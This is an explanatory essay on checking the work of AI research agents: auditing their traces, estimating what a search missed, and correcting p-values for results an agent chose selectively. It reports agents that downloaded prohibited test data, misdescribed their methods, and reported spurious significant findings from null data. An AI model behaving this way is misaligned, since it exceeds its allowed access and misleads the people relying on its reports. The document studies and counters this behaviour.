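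By this test, a transcript with the final results was not sufficient for any of the 12 kinds of claim that Zhu and Chang considered. Their own format was sufficient for all 12, as they had designed it to be. Keeping the records added 0.021% to the time the model took and used about 10 kilobytes per transaction.

One operator held all the signing keys in this test, so the separation of roles existed only in software. The specification was also hard to interpret. In an exploratory check, a language model that read it correctly predicted the program's verdict on only 3 of 11 planted faults. A principal and an agent could likewise disagree about what an approved plan requires.

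### How well reading the trace works

Nobody on the drug team wants to read thousands of log entries, so another AI agent may have to do it. Queen and colleagues tested how well AI agents do this kind of auditing. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems that had built classifiers for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, the AI research system Kosmos, and a coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue. They used a Claude model to falsify 25 of each system's claims, for instance by inflating a number or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, tried to find the false claims using the traces.

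The score, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall *R* (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Sol scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's traces, about what an auditor would score by catching 24 of the 25 false claims and raising one false alarm. Terra and Luna came close. All three scored lower on the traces of Kosmos and the coding agent, and Terra and Luna dropped more than Sol.

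With only the reports, Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. If its flags were at least as accurate as guesses, a score of 0.268 means it caught only four or five of the 25 false claims. Seeing the trace helped much more here than in Luo and colleagues' earlier test.

The layout of the trace matters as well as its contents. A false claim in the Kosmos report gave the coverage of one type of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. Another report was altered to remove a warning that the coding agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three audits missed the removal, although the evidence was in the trace, scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues designed both DiscoveryAgent's trace format and the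 test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

The test also made half of all claims false. If only five in 100 were false, an auditor with the same error rates would catch nearly all five but also flag three or four true claims. About four in ten flags would then be wrong, and a person would have to check them.

People found the task much harder. Queen and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The four who also had the full record and an audit agent found an average of 3.5, 14 times as many but only about a tenth of the total. The first group was not allowed to use AI tools, so the study doesn't separate the value of the record from the value of AI help.

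An audit agent also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data, which its instructions prohibited. The audit agent identified the round when this happened. Because the system saved its state regularly, the researchers could go back to the end of the fifth round, block the download and rerun the later rounds.

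### Accurate records of the wrong steps

In the autoimmune project, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose by duplication of a common ancestor. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as one family. The log recorded this step accurately, but the groups made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. Readers of the log needed to know how biologists name genes to spot the error.

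A record can also be complete and still lack a check nobody thought to plan. DiscoveryAgent reported that the genes in its main finding were unusually likely to be suitable drug targets. The original run had not accounted for how extensively each gene had been annotated. When a later analysis did, most of the association weakened, and only the link to small-molecule drugs held up.

The drug search could fail in the same way. Suppose the nurse used a brand name that the manufacturer has since withdrawn, and the pharmacist left it off the list. The agent runs every planned query, reads every match and truthfully reports "none found, plan completed". Every claim can be traced to a log entry and every hash matches, but the agent never opened the nurse's note. To learn how often this happens, the team has to test the search on records whose contents it already knows.

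## Measuring how much a search missed

The team can test how complete a search was without relying on the agent's own account. It can withhold records it already knows about and check whether the agent finds them, compare the agent's finds with those of another search, or read a sample of what the agent rejected. Asking the agent how sure it is would be easier but unreliable. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), the models that found nearly all the relevant studies often gave some of the least accurate confidence figures.

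### Known items

Suppose a pharmacist writes 20 fictional notes, each describing harm to a patient on both drugs, and the team adds them to a copy of the files. The agent doesn't know that they are there. It reports 17 of them, so

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{\text{known items found}}{\text{known items}} = \frac{17}{20} = 85\%$$

With only 20 items, luck has a large effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from 62% to 97%. If the agent had found 136 of 160, also 85%, the interval would be about 79% to 90%.

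The estimate applies to real notes only if they are as hard to find as the fictional ones. Suppose the agent found all ten fictional notes that used generic names, five of the six that used brand names, and two of the four that were scanned pages. If half of the real notes are scans, a quarter use generic names, and a quarter use brand names, the expected recall is 71%. The interval is also too narrow if several misses share a cause, such as a single brand name that the agent never tried.

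Medical librarians usually test a search with real studies instead of invented ones. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three versions of a standard search filter on the studies included in 105 Cochrane reviews. The versions retrieved between 91% and 98% of the studies. But those reviews had used the filter, so studies that it can't find may be missing from the test. IQWiG, a German agency that assesses medical treatments, routinely checks its searches against a set of known studies, according to *Routine development of objectively derived search strategies*.

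Measured recall can vary widely with the items used to test a search. *Electronic search strategies to identify reports of cluster randomized trials in MEDLINE* tested one strategy on trials from several earlier reviews. The strategy retrieved 8 of the 16 trials in one review and 33 of the 36 in another. Recall can also depend on how many items there are to find. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of agents that search for academic papers, the best agent's recall fell from 41% on questions with 5 to 25 correct papers to 28% on those with 151 to 200.

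Known items can also show where a system loses information. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) plants pairs of contradictory facts and checks whether both facts appear in what the agents read, the subagents' reports, the lead agent's evidence and the final report. The drug team can do a similar check by looking in the agent's log for the notes missing from its report. If the agent opened two of the three missing notes, better search terms could have helped it find only the third.

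The team should also count false alarms, because an agent that reported every record would find every planted note. In *TaxoBench* (2026), where the known items are papers that experts cited, three newer agents had higher recall mainly because they listed more papers, and a smaller share of those papers was relevant.

### A second search

The other two tests rely on counting relevant records, so they can't be applied directly when the agent reports "none found". The team can instead count the records found at an earlier step. Suppose the agent lists 40 records of patients who took both drugs and reports that none describes an interaction. For these tests, a record is relevant if it shows a patient taking both drugs, whether or not it mentions any harm.

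A second search finds 30 relevant records, of which 24 are also on the agent's list. It therefore found 24 of the agent's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the relevant records, its 30 finds imply that there are 50:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that each search found, and *m* is the number that both found. Together the searches found 46, which leaves about four that both missed. The agent found 80% of the estimated total of 50. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 46 and 55, so the agent probably found between 73% and 87% of it. Biologists call the method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium,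 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula to estimate the number of unreported cases. That version adds a small correction and gives almost the same total here.

Some medical reviewers report an estimate of how many articles their search missed. *Integrated programs for mothers with substance abuse issues* estimated that its search had missed eight, with an interval from 2 to 24, and concluded that it had captured about 90% of the literature, enough to avoid bias.

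The method assumes that the searches miss records independently, which is probably not true of two agents built on the same model. Suppose another 50 relevant records use only B's brand name, which neither agent tries. The counts of 40, 30 and 24 stay the same, and so does the estimate of 50, but there are 100 relevant records and the agent found only 40% of them. If both agents ran identical queries and returned the same 40 records, the formula would give a recall of 100%.

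*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) provides data for testing the overlap formula. Models reviewed material with 150 known errors. Two reviews by different models found 56 and 64 of them, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula gives an estimated total of 102 errors, about a third too low. That estimate implies that the pair caught 83% of the errors, but they actually caught 57%. Two reviews by the same model together caught only 43%.

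The overlap is still useful as a limit. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, assume only that when one agent finds a relevant item, the other is no less likely to find it. The number that both missed is then at least

$$\frac{(\text{found only by the first}) \times (\text{found only by the second})}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{16 \times 6}{24} = 4$$

So the agent's recall is at most 80%, apart from sampling error, and the overlap provides no useful minimum. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers for a conference pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. Judging by the overlap among the reviewers, at least 150 acceptable papers never reached the experts. Recall is therefore at most 44%, but it could be as low as 13%.

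The assumption fails if the agents specialize. If one agent reads mostly scans and the other mostly typed notes, they will find few of the same items even when they miss very little between them, and the formula will overestimate the number missing.

Chang and Zhang also give an upper limit on how many new items one more agent would find on average. If the agents are interchangeable, the limit is the number of items found by exactly one agent so far, divided by the number of agents. For the drug team, 22 records were found by only one of the two agents, so a third would add no more than 22/2 = 11 records on average. The limit doesn't apply if the new agent is of a different kind.

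A different kind of searcher can find records that every run of a model misses. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared seven language-model runs with two human workflows on 316 relevant records. Seven of these records appeared in only one of the nine outputs, always a human one. Comparing the model runs with one another could not have revealed those seven records. The study also could not count any record that all its original searches had missed.

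The team should do the calculation itself from the two lists. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was told to use capture-recapture and named the method in its work, but had instead scaled up a small sample.

### A sample of what was rejected

To estimate what every agent missed, someone has to read records that no agent selected. The agent listed 40 of the 10,000 records and rejected the other 9,960. The team draws 300 of the rejected records at random, and a pharmacist reads them and finds none relevant.

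The agent could have missed most of the relevant records even though the sample of 300 contained none. If 1% of the rejected records were relevant, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% are relevant. But 1% of 9,960 is about 100 records, more than twice the 40 the agent found, so recall could be as low as 40/140, or 29%.

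Lawyers call the share of rejected documents that are relevant *elusion*. In large American lawsuits, each side must search its own files and hand over what the other side has requested, so the receiving side has the same problem as the drug team, except that an opponent did the search instead of an agent. An elusion rate alone doesn't show what share of the relevant documents a search found. If the agent had found 400 relevant records and 1% of the remaining 9,600 were also relevant, it would have missed 96, and recall would be 81%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* treats an elusion sample alone as inadequate validation.

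Sellers of review software sometimes advertise that a sample of 385 documents has a margin of error of 5 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this margin applies to the share of all documents that are relevant, not to recall. If 50 of the 10,000 hospital records are relevant, a sample of 385 will contain about two of them, far too few to measure what share of the relevant records the agent found.

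A federal court in Illinois ordered a better test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). It required a sample of 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that software had excluded unread. The parties had to mix the 3,000 documents so that the lawyer who judged them could not tell which group each came from. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each group's sample by the size of the whole group gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the group contains.

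Suppose 90% of the 20,000 documents a search selected are relevant (18,000). So are 2% of the 30,000 that people rejected (600) and 1% of the 400,000 that software excluded (4,000). Recall is then 18,000/22,600, or about 80%. Most of the misses are among the documents that software excluded, because that group is so large, even though it has the lowest rate of relevant documents.

Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove one, because the content of the missed documents also matters. A federal court in Virginia used the same range in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020). The court set the sample of rejected documents at a size large enough to estimate recall to within 3 percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 documents.

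Both orders assume the collection was complete before the review began. If keywords removed documents earlier, the sample doesn't cover them. A research agent's filtering script can create the same gap. If the team samples only records that passed a filter for generic names, the nurse's note can't be in the sample. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommend one sample across the whole collection for reviews that combine several methods. Three of them work for Relativity, which sells review software.

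A principal who wants these figures should ask for them before the work starts. In a case described in Peck's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to decide which documents to hand over. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and error rates, but the court denied the request because they had not shown a specific deficiency. By contrast, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed in advance to exchange prompts, validation figures and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

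Low recall may matter less if the missed documents repeat what the search found. *FOMO* (2021) calculates that the chance of finding a new fact in the missed documents is 3.6% when recall is 70% and 4.3% when it is 60%. The calculation assumes these documents are a random sample of the relevant ones, but searches tend to miss documents that differ from the rest, such as a note that uses an unfamiliar brand name.

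### Stopping with a stated confidence

The same sampling can tell a searcher when to stop. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, start with software that puts the most promising records first. At some point the reviewers switch to reading the remaining records at random. They work out the smallest number of relevant records that could have been left at the switch if recall is still below the target:

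$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{\rho_{\text{seen}}}{\tau} - \rho_0 + 1 \right\rfloor$$

Here *τ* is the target recall, *ρ*<sub>0</sub> is the number of relevant records found before the switch, *ρ*<sub>seen</sub> is the number found so far, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers stop when the random reading would have had less than a 5% chance of finding so few relevant records if *K* had been left. The drug agent's 40 finds give the following requirements if the random reading finds nothing.

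| Target recall | Smallest number left if the target was missed (*K*) | Rejected records to read |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | About 700 |
| 80% | 11 | About 2,400 |
| 90% | 5 | About 4,500 |
| 95% | 3 | About 6,300 |

Medical reviewers commonly aim for 95%. For the drug team, that would mean having people read almost two thirds of the files, which removes most of the reason for using an agent. The rule saves more work when there are many relevant records, because a few misses then barely lower recall.

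Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 sets of records with a target of 95% recall. It missed the target in 3.3% of runs, within the 5% it allows, and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues later noted in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) that recall was 53% or less in the worst twentieth of those runs.

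Another common rule is to estimate the number of relevant studies from an initial sample and stop after finding that many. In 35,000 simulated screenings, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, found that this worked reliably only 2% of the time, though they required it to find every relevant study, which is much stricter than requiring 95%. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 published reviews that let software exclude records unread, and 57 of them gave no stopping criterion.

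Checking repeatedly can also spoil a valid test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives an example in which reviewers want to find half of all relevant documents. They draw ten relevant documents at random and stop when their search reaches the fifth of them. On average, they will have found only 45% of all relevant documents, because they stop the first time the sample looks good enough. Under a valid rule, they must find more than the target share of the sample before stopping. The paper also shows that a larger sample usually reduces the total number of documents reviewers read, including the sample, since those with a small sample have to read many extra documents to be safe.

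Similar guarantees exist for language models that check citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses labeled examples to decide how suspicious a citation must look before the system sends it to a person. With 25 examples and a target of catching 90% of faulty citations, the ordinary method caught 85% and a corrected one caught 92%. The guarantee holds only if the faults that occur in actual use resemble those in the examples. When they didn't, recalibrating on examples from actual use restored the guarantee, but people then had more citations to review.

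*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes to stop reading once the records seen so far contain enough information for a decision, instead of aiming for a recall target. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and most conclusions still agreed with the full evidence. The method is better suited to questions answered by combining many studies than to searches in which one note could change the decision.

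### What an estimate of recall does to "none found"

An estimate of recall can replace the guessed detection probability in the null-report formula. The table uses the team's prior of 40%.

| Test result | Recall | Risk after "none found" |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 planted notes found | 85% (62% to 97%) | 9% (2% to 20%) |
| Second search shares 24 records | 80% at most, before sampling error | 12% at least |
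| 300 rejected records read, none relevant | 29% or more | 32% or less |
| 2,400 rejected records read, none relevant | 80% or more | 12% or less |

The team can tolerate a risk of 10%, which requires a detection probability of at least 83%. The agent's result on the planted notes seems to meet this, but only just. If the team considered every value of the agent's recall equally likely before the test, its average estimate afterward would be 18/22, or 82%, and the risk would be 11%. One more find would lower the risk to 8%. To be 95% confident that the detection probability is at least 83%, the team would need the agent to find all 20 planted notes, or at least 90 out of 100.

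The planted notes measure the whole task, including whether the agent recognizes harm when it reads about it, while the other tests measure only whether it found the records of patients who took both drugs. If it found 80% of those records and would recognize an interaction in 95% of the ones it found, the detection probability is 76% and the risk is 14%.

Searching a random sample of the rejected records for the interaction itself would help little. If the files contain only one note of it, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that note.

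### Searches with no list to sample from

A hospital has a list of its records, but no such list exists for the possible faults in a program or explanations of an experiment. The team can't draw a random sample of the possibilities the agent left out, because the agent never considered most of them.

Capture-recapture estimates how many items a search missed, but only among those the searchers were capable of finding. The statistician Anne Chao's version estimates the number of unseen items as *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of items found once and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number found twice. If repeated runs found 12 faults once and six twice, about 12 more would remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao's method to samples drawn by language models, warns that the result describes what its own sampling process has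 yet to draw, not what no process could find. If no agent tests what happens when two users save a file at once, faults of that kind will not affect the estimate.

Planting known items works better with AI agents. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a program, and the agent finds 17 of them and eight real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 8/0.85 = 9.4 real faults in total, so one or two remain undiscovered. If they are half as easy to find, there are about 19, and 11 remain. The developer can't tell from this test which is true, because nobody knows how hard the undiscovered faults are to find.

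The result therefore applies only to the kinds of fault the developer thought to plant. *The More the Better?* (2026), which tests language models on a financial review, reports the share of planted defects caught for each kind, along with the false-alarm rate. A few planted faults also give little evidence about a single run. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) plants four defects per run and combines results from 160 defects for each model, which measures the model's general performance but not how thorough it was in any one run.

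To test a search for hypotheses, a principal can withhold a result she already knows and see whether the agent reaches it. The shadow evaluations did something similar with unpublished papers. The result has to be absent from the agent's training data, or the agent may remember it. Each test also checks for only one result. Rediscovering a known explanation shows that the agent can find one like it, but the principal can't use that to calculate the probability that no better explanation exists.

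## Re-running the agent to correct for discarded results

An agent can also mislead the principal by leaving out results it found. Suppose the drug-safety team asks whether patients who took A and B together had more serious bleeds than patients who took only one. The agent could define "serious" in five ways and look at four age groups, which gives it 20 analyses to choose from. It reports one, in which patients over 75 who took both drugs bled more often than those who took only one, with a p-value of 2%.

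A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. When there is no real effect, one test in 20 comes out significant by luck. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tests does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The lowest of the 20 p-values will be 2% or less a third of the time, even if the combination is harmless. The chance is somewhat lower when the tests overlap, as they would here, because a bleed that meets one definition of "serious" often meets another. But a reader who sees only the reported test will take its 2% at face value.

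The agent can do this without intending to. It might plot the bleeds by age, notice that the gap is widest among the over-75s, and test only that group. Its log would then contain one test, and its report would omit nothing. But with different data it would have tested a different group, so the chance of a false positive is close to that of testing all four groups, about 19%.

Preregistration prevents this, but it also rules out the exploration that many people want from an agent. The team can instead erase the agent's memory, which it couldn't do with a human analyst, then give the agent slightly different data and see whether it makes the same choice.

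### What agents report when there is nothing to find

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment program with 2,000 participants each. The program had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at either 6 or 12 months. They gave each dataset to an agent, told it to explore as it saw fit, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The prompt told the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

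OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. An honest test planned in advance would have been significant 5% of the time. An agent that always reported its best result would need about 76 independent tests to reach 98%.

The individual tests were sound. Programs that Luna wrote for a similar trial gave a significant result on only 4% to 6% of new datasets without effects, as they should. The false findings came from choosing which test to report. Gunsilius and colleagues describe the pressure in their prompt as relatively mild, but they did ask for something compelling, so these rates of false findings don't apply to an agent told to run one specific test.

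### The replay method

To correct a reported p-value, Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Their method, which they call replay, has six steps.

1. Give the agent the full data and a fixed prompt. It reports an analysis with a p-value, *u*, and supplies the code.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data, never using the same record twice in one sample.
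3. Run the saved code on every sample. Call a sample favorable if the code gives a p-value of *u* or lower, and unfavorable otherwise.
4. Reset the agent to its original state and prompt, and have it analyze one sample from scratch. Repeat this for many samples of both kinds.
5. After each run, ask the agent to state which analysis it chose. Only then show it the original analysis and ask whether the two are the same.
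6. Compare how often the agent chose the original analysis on favorable and unfavorable samples.

An agent that chose the over-75s for a medical reason should choose them about equally often on favorable and unfavorable samples. Suppose instead that it chooses them on 30 of 100 favorable samples and 10 of 100 unfavorable ones, and that the reported p-value was 2%.

Now imagine 10,000 hospitals where the combination is harmless. The test on the over-75s gives a p-value of 2% or less in 200 of them by luck, and the agent reports the test in 60 of those 200 (30%). In the other 9,800 hospitals, it reports the test 980 times (10%). Readers therefore see the test 1,040 times, and its p-value is 2% or less in 60 of them. The corrected p-value is 60/1,040, or 5.8%, so the result is no longer significant.

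In general, if *a*<sub>1</sub> is the share of favorable samples on which the agent repeats its choice and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the share of unfavorable ones,

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}, \qquad \text{corrected p-value} = \lambda u$$

The selection multiplier, *λ*, is 2.9 in this example. If the agent chose the over-75s equally often on favorable and unfavorable samples, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 2%. If it chose them on 30% of favorable samples but only 1% of unfavorable ones, the multiplier would be 19 and the corrected p-value 38%.

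The corrected p-value is itself an estimate. With 100 re-runs of each kind, chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 3% to 11% in the example. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore count a result as significant only if the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the corrected p-value is below 5%.

The method doesn't require a list of the analyses the agent tried or might have tried. That is a great advantage, because nobody could write such a list for an agent that invents its own analyses.

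### Assumptions and costs

The prompt must stay the same throughout and must not have been written in response to the data. If a pharmacist reads the agent's first results and tells it to concentrate on older patients, she has made part of the selection, and resetting the agent doesn't erase what she learned from those results.

The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, supply code that carries it out, and judge correctly whether two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent". It is demanding, given how often Lee and colleagues found AI-written papers that didn't match their own code. A second, stronger model can check the matches, as GPT-6.1-Sol did for Luna in one application.

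The correction also assumes that selection is stable, meaning that the agent favors good-looking results about as strongly on the small samples as on the full data. The samples have to be small because any chance pattern that led to the agent's original choice would probably also appear in a sample with nearly all the records. But a moderate difference that the agent notices among 10,000 patients may be undetectable among 1,000. The agent would then choose differently for reasons unrelated to the original selection, and more re-runs wouldn't fix the error.

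The method also requires the agent to repeat its choice often enough for the repeats to be counted. In the simulated trials, 19 of 99 analyses never reappeared in any re-run, so the method gave no estimate for them, and Gunsilius and colleagues treated those results as not significant. A vague request such as "find me something interesting" makes it more likely that an analysis won't reappear. The records must also be independent of one another, or fall into independent groups such as countries. The method doesn't cover time series or maps.

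Re-running the agent takes most of the time. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. The simulations used 240 or 640 re-runs per reported result, and the applications to real data used 1,000 and 3,000. Using a short pilot to decide how to divide the re-runs between favorable and unfavorable samples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

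### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated trials and on real data from three published economics studies. In two of the studies, they shuffled the record of who received the treatment. In the third, they added a treatment that had never taken place. Any significant effect of treatment was therefore false.

| Data without real effects | Datasets | Significant as Luna reported it | Significant after correction |
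|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment program | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness program | 34 | 100.0% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 34 | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Survey on ethical shopping | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |

The three real studies together give a rate of 5.9%. Another simulation replaced the agent with a simple program that chose results by a known rule, and the corrected rate was 4.2%. These rates are all close to the intended 5%, but the samples are small. Five false findings in 99 datasets are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

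The correction also removes some true findings. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the simulated program raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected result was significant 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. A principal who already knows which outcome matters will do better to specify the test in advance than to let the agent explore and then correct its result.

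### Two sets of published data

One application used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. Gunsilius and colleagues, writing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked Luna how immigration relates to public support for welfare and told it to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna tried six measures of support and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although a negative result was awkward for the client. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, with a p-value of 1.23%.

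The extra tests seem to have driven Luna's decision, although its log described them as a check of breadth and said they did not. In the re-runs, Luna repeated its choice on 79 of 500 favorable samples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, which gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 2.99%. The result is still significant, even allowing for luck in the re-runs.

The other application used data from a 1994 study in which David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Luna reported that the increase added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 2.52%. It repeated this analysis on 12.6% of favorable samples and 7.2% of unfavorable ones. The corrected p-value is 4.33%, but the upper bound is 5.2%, so the result is no longer significant by the stricter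 standard.

The finished analyses gave little sign of this selection. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses in the re-runs methodologically sound. But the agents were 2 to 12.6 times as likely, depending on the measure, to choose a measure of employment when it gave the most significant result.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data. Its stated reason for not leading with the most significant result was that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its runs, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behavior on one task is not a reason to skip the check on another.

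Both applications used samples of more than a third of the data, whereas the table's tests with real agents used a tenth. The table is therefore only indirect evidence that the correction was accurate in these two cases.

### Why the agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for it themselves. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. After 20 tests, a p-value of 2% becomes 40%. Holm's method is similar but slightly less strict.

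These corrections are valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. Agents instead count the tests they happened to run. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 2.7% to 70%, which eliminated the finding. On samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Across all its re-runs, Sol reported 129 distinct analyses, so its list of 26 was too short for a valid correction. Correcting for even 38 would have raised the p-value to 100%. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 5.3%.

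Agents also apply their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but they never submitted the corrected p-value with the headline finding. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the written reports on significant findings gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

An agent's correction can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 runs in which the simulated data contained a real effect and Sol reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and did not correct in the other nine. Its final results were significant in 30 of the 49 runs, compared with 39 when the correction depended on how selectively Sol reported that analysis. Sol could reach opposite conclusions from almost the same evidence because it corrected in one run and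 not in another.

### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Readers can also judge a reported result by comparing it with what other reasonable analyses of the same data would have found. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) presents a method for doing this, developed after studying how analysts' beliefs affect their results. The paper builds on an earlier study in which 42 teams of researchers analyzed survey data on immigration and welfare. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points of support for each percentage point of immigration.

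Miao and colleagues gave the same question to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told each agent to analyze the data rigorously and included a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, but they didn't tell it what to find. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and then reported one of the 100. The gap between the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the human teams.

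The groups obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they learned which analyses favored their side. When simple analyses showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent accepted it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent with similar results attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Each group then widened the gap further by choosing to report a result that favored its side. A smaller gap remained even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any connection with support for welfare.

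Reviewers found little wrong with the individual reports. Across this question and three others, on coffee, social media and gut bacteria, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports (86%). Three human reviewers checked each report in a sample of 40, and 31 reports (78%) got a pass from at least two of them. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so passing is weak evidence that a report was correct. But reports on both sides of each question passed at similar rates. A principal who received only one report would have had no reason to suspect that another agent could defend the opposite conclusion.

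The method that Miao and colleagues propose, the *agentic bootstrap*, uses agents to map the range of defensible results. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents in favor of immigration, 20 against it and 20 with no stated view. They recorded every analysis the agents tried, about 6,000 in all, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. The *m-value* of a reported result then measures how extreme it is within this pool:

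$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of results at or below it},\ \text{share at or above it})$$

If 12% of the analyses in the pool gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is about 24%, which is unremarkable. An analysis drawn at random from the pool would have an m-value under 5% about one time in 20.

Of 897 results reported by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value under 5%. The share was 40% among the humans' statistically significant results and 17% among the agents'. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could also partly reflect differences in method, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried.

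A single confidence interval may also reveal little of the uncertainty in a result. The middle 95% of the pool's estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of one analysis, so for this question the choice of analysis mattered more than who happened to answer the survey.

### Which of the two methods to use

Replay runs the same prompt on different data, while the agentic bootstrap varies the analysis of a single dataset, so the two methods can give conflicting results. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's immigration result by running 60 agents with different views.

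| | Replay | Agentic bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | How far selection by this agent distorts its p-value | How extreme the result is among defensible analyses |
| What it requires | The same agent, prompt and tools, and the data | The data and any capable agent |
| Runs in these studies | 240 to 3,000 for each reported result | 60 for each question |
| Luna's immigration result | p-value rises from 1.2% to 3.0% | m-value of 23% |

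Luna selected its result partly for its significance, but the result was also typical of what other agents found. A principal needs the p-value to judge whether the evidence is as strong as the agent claims, but will learn more from the m-value about whether another competent analyst would agree.

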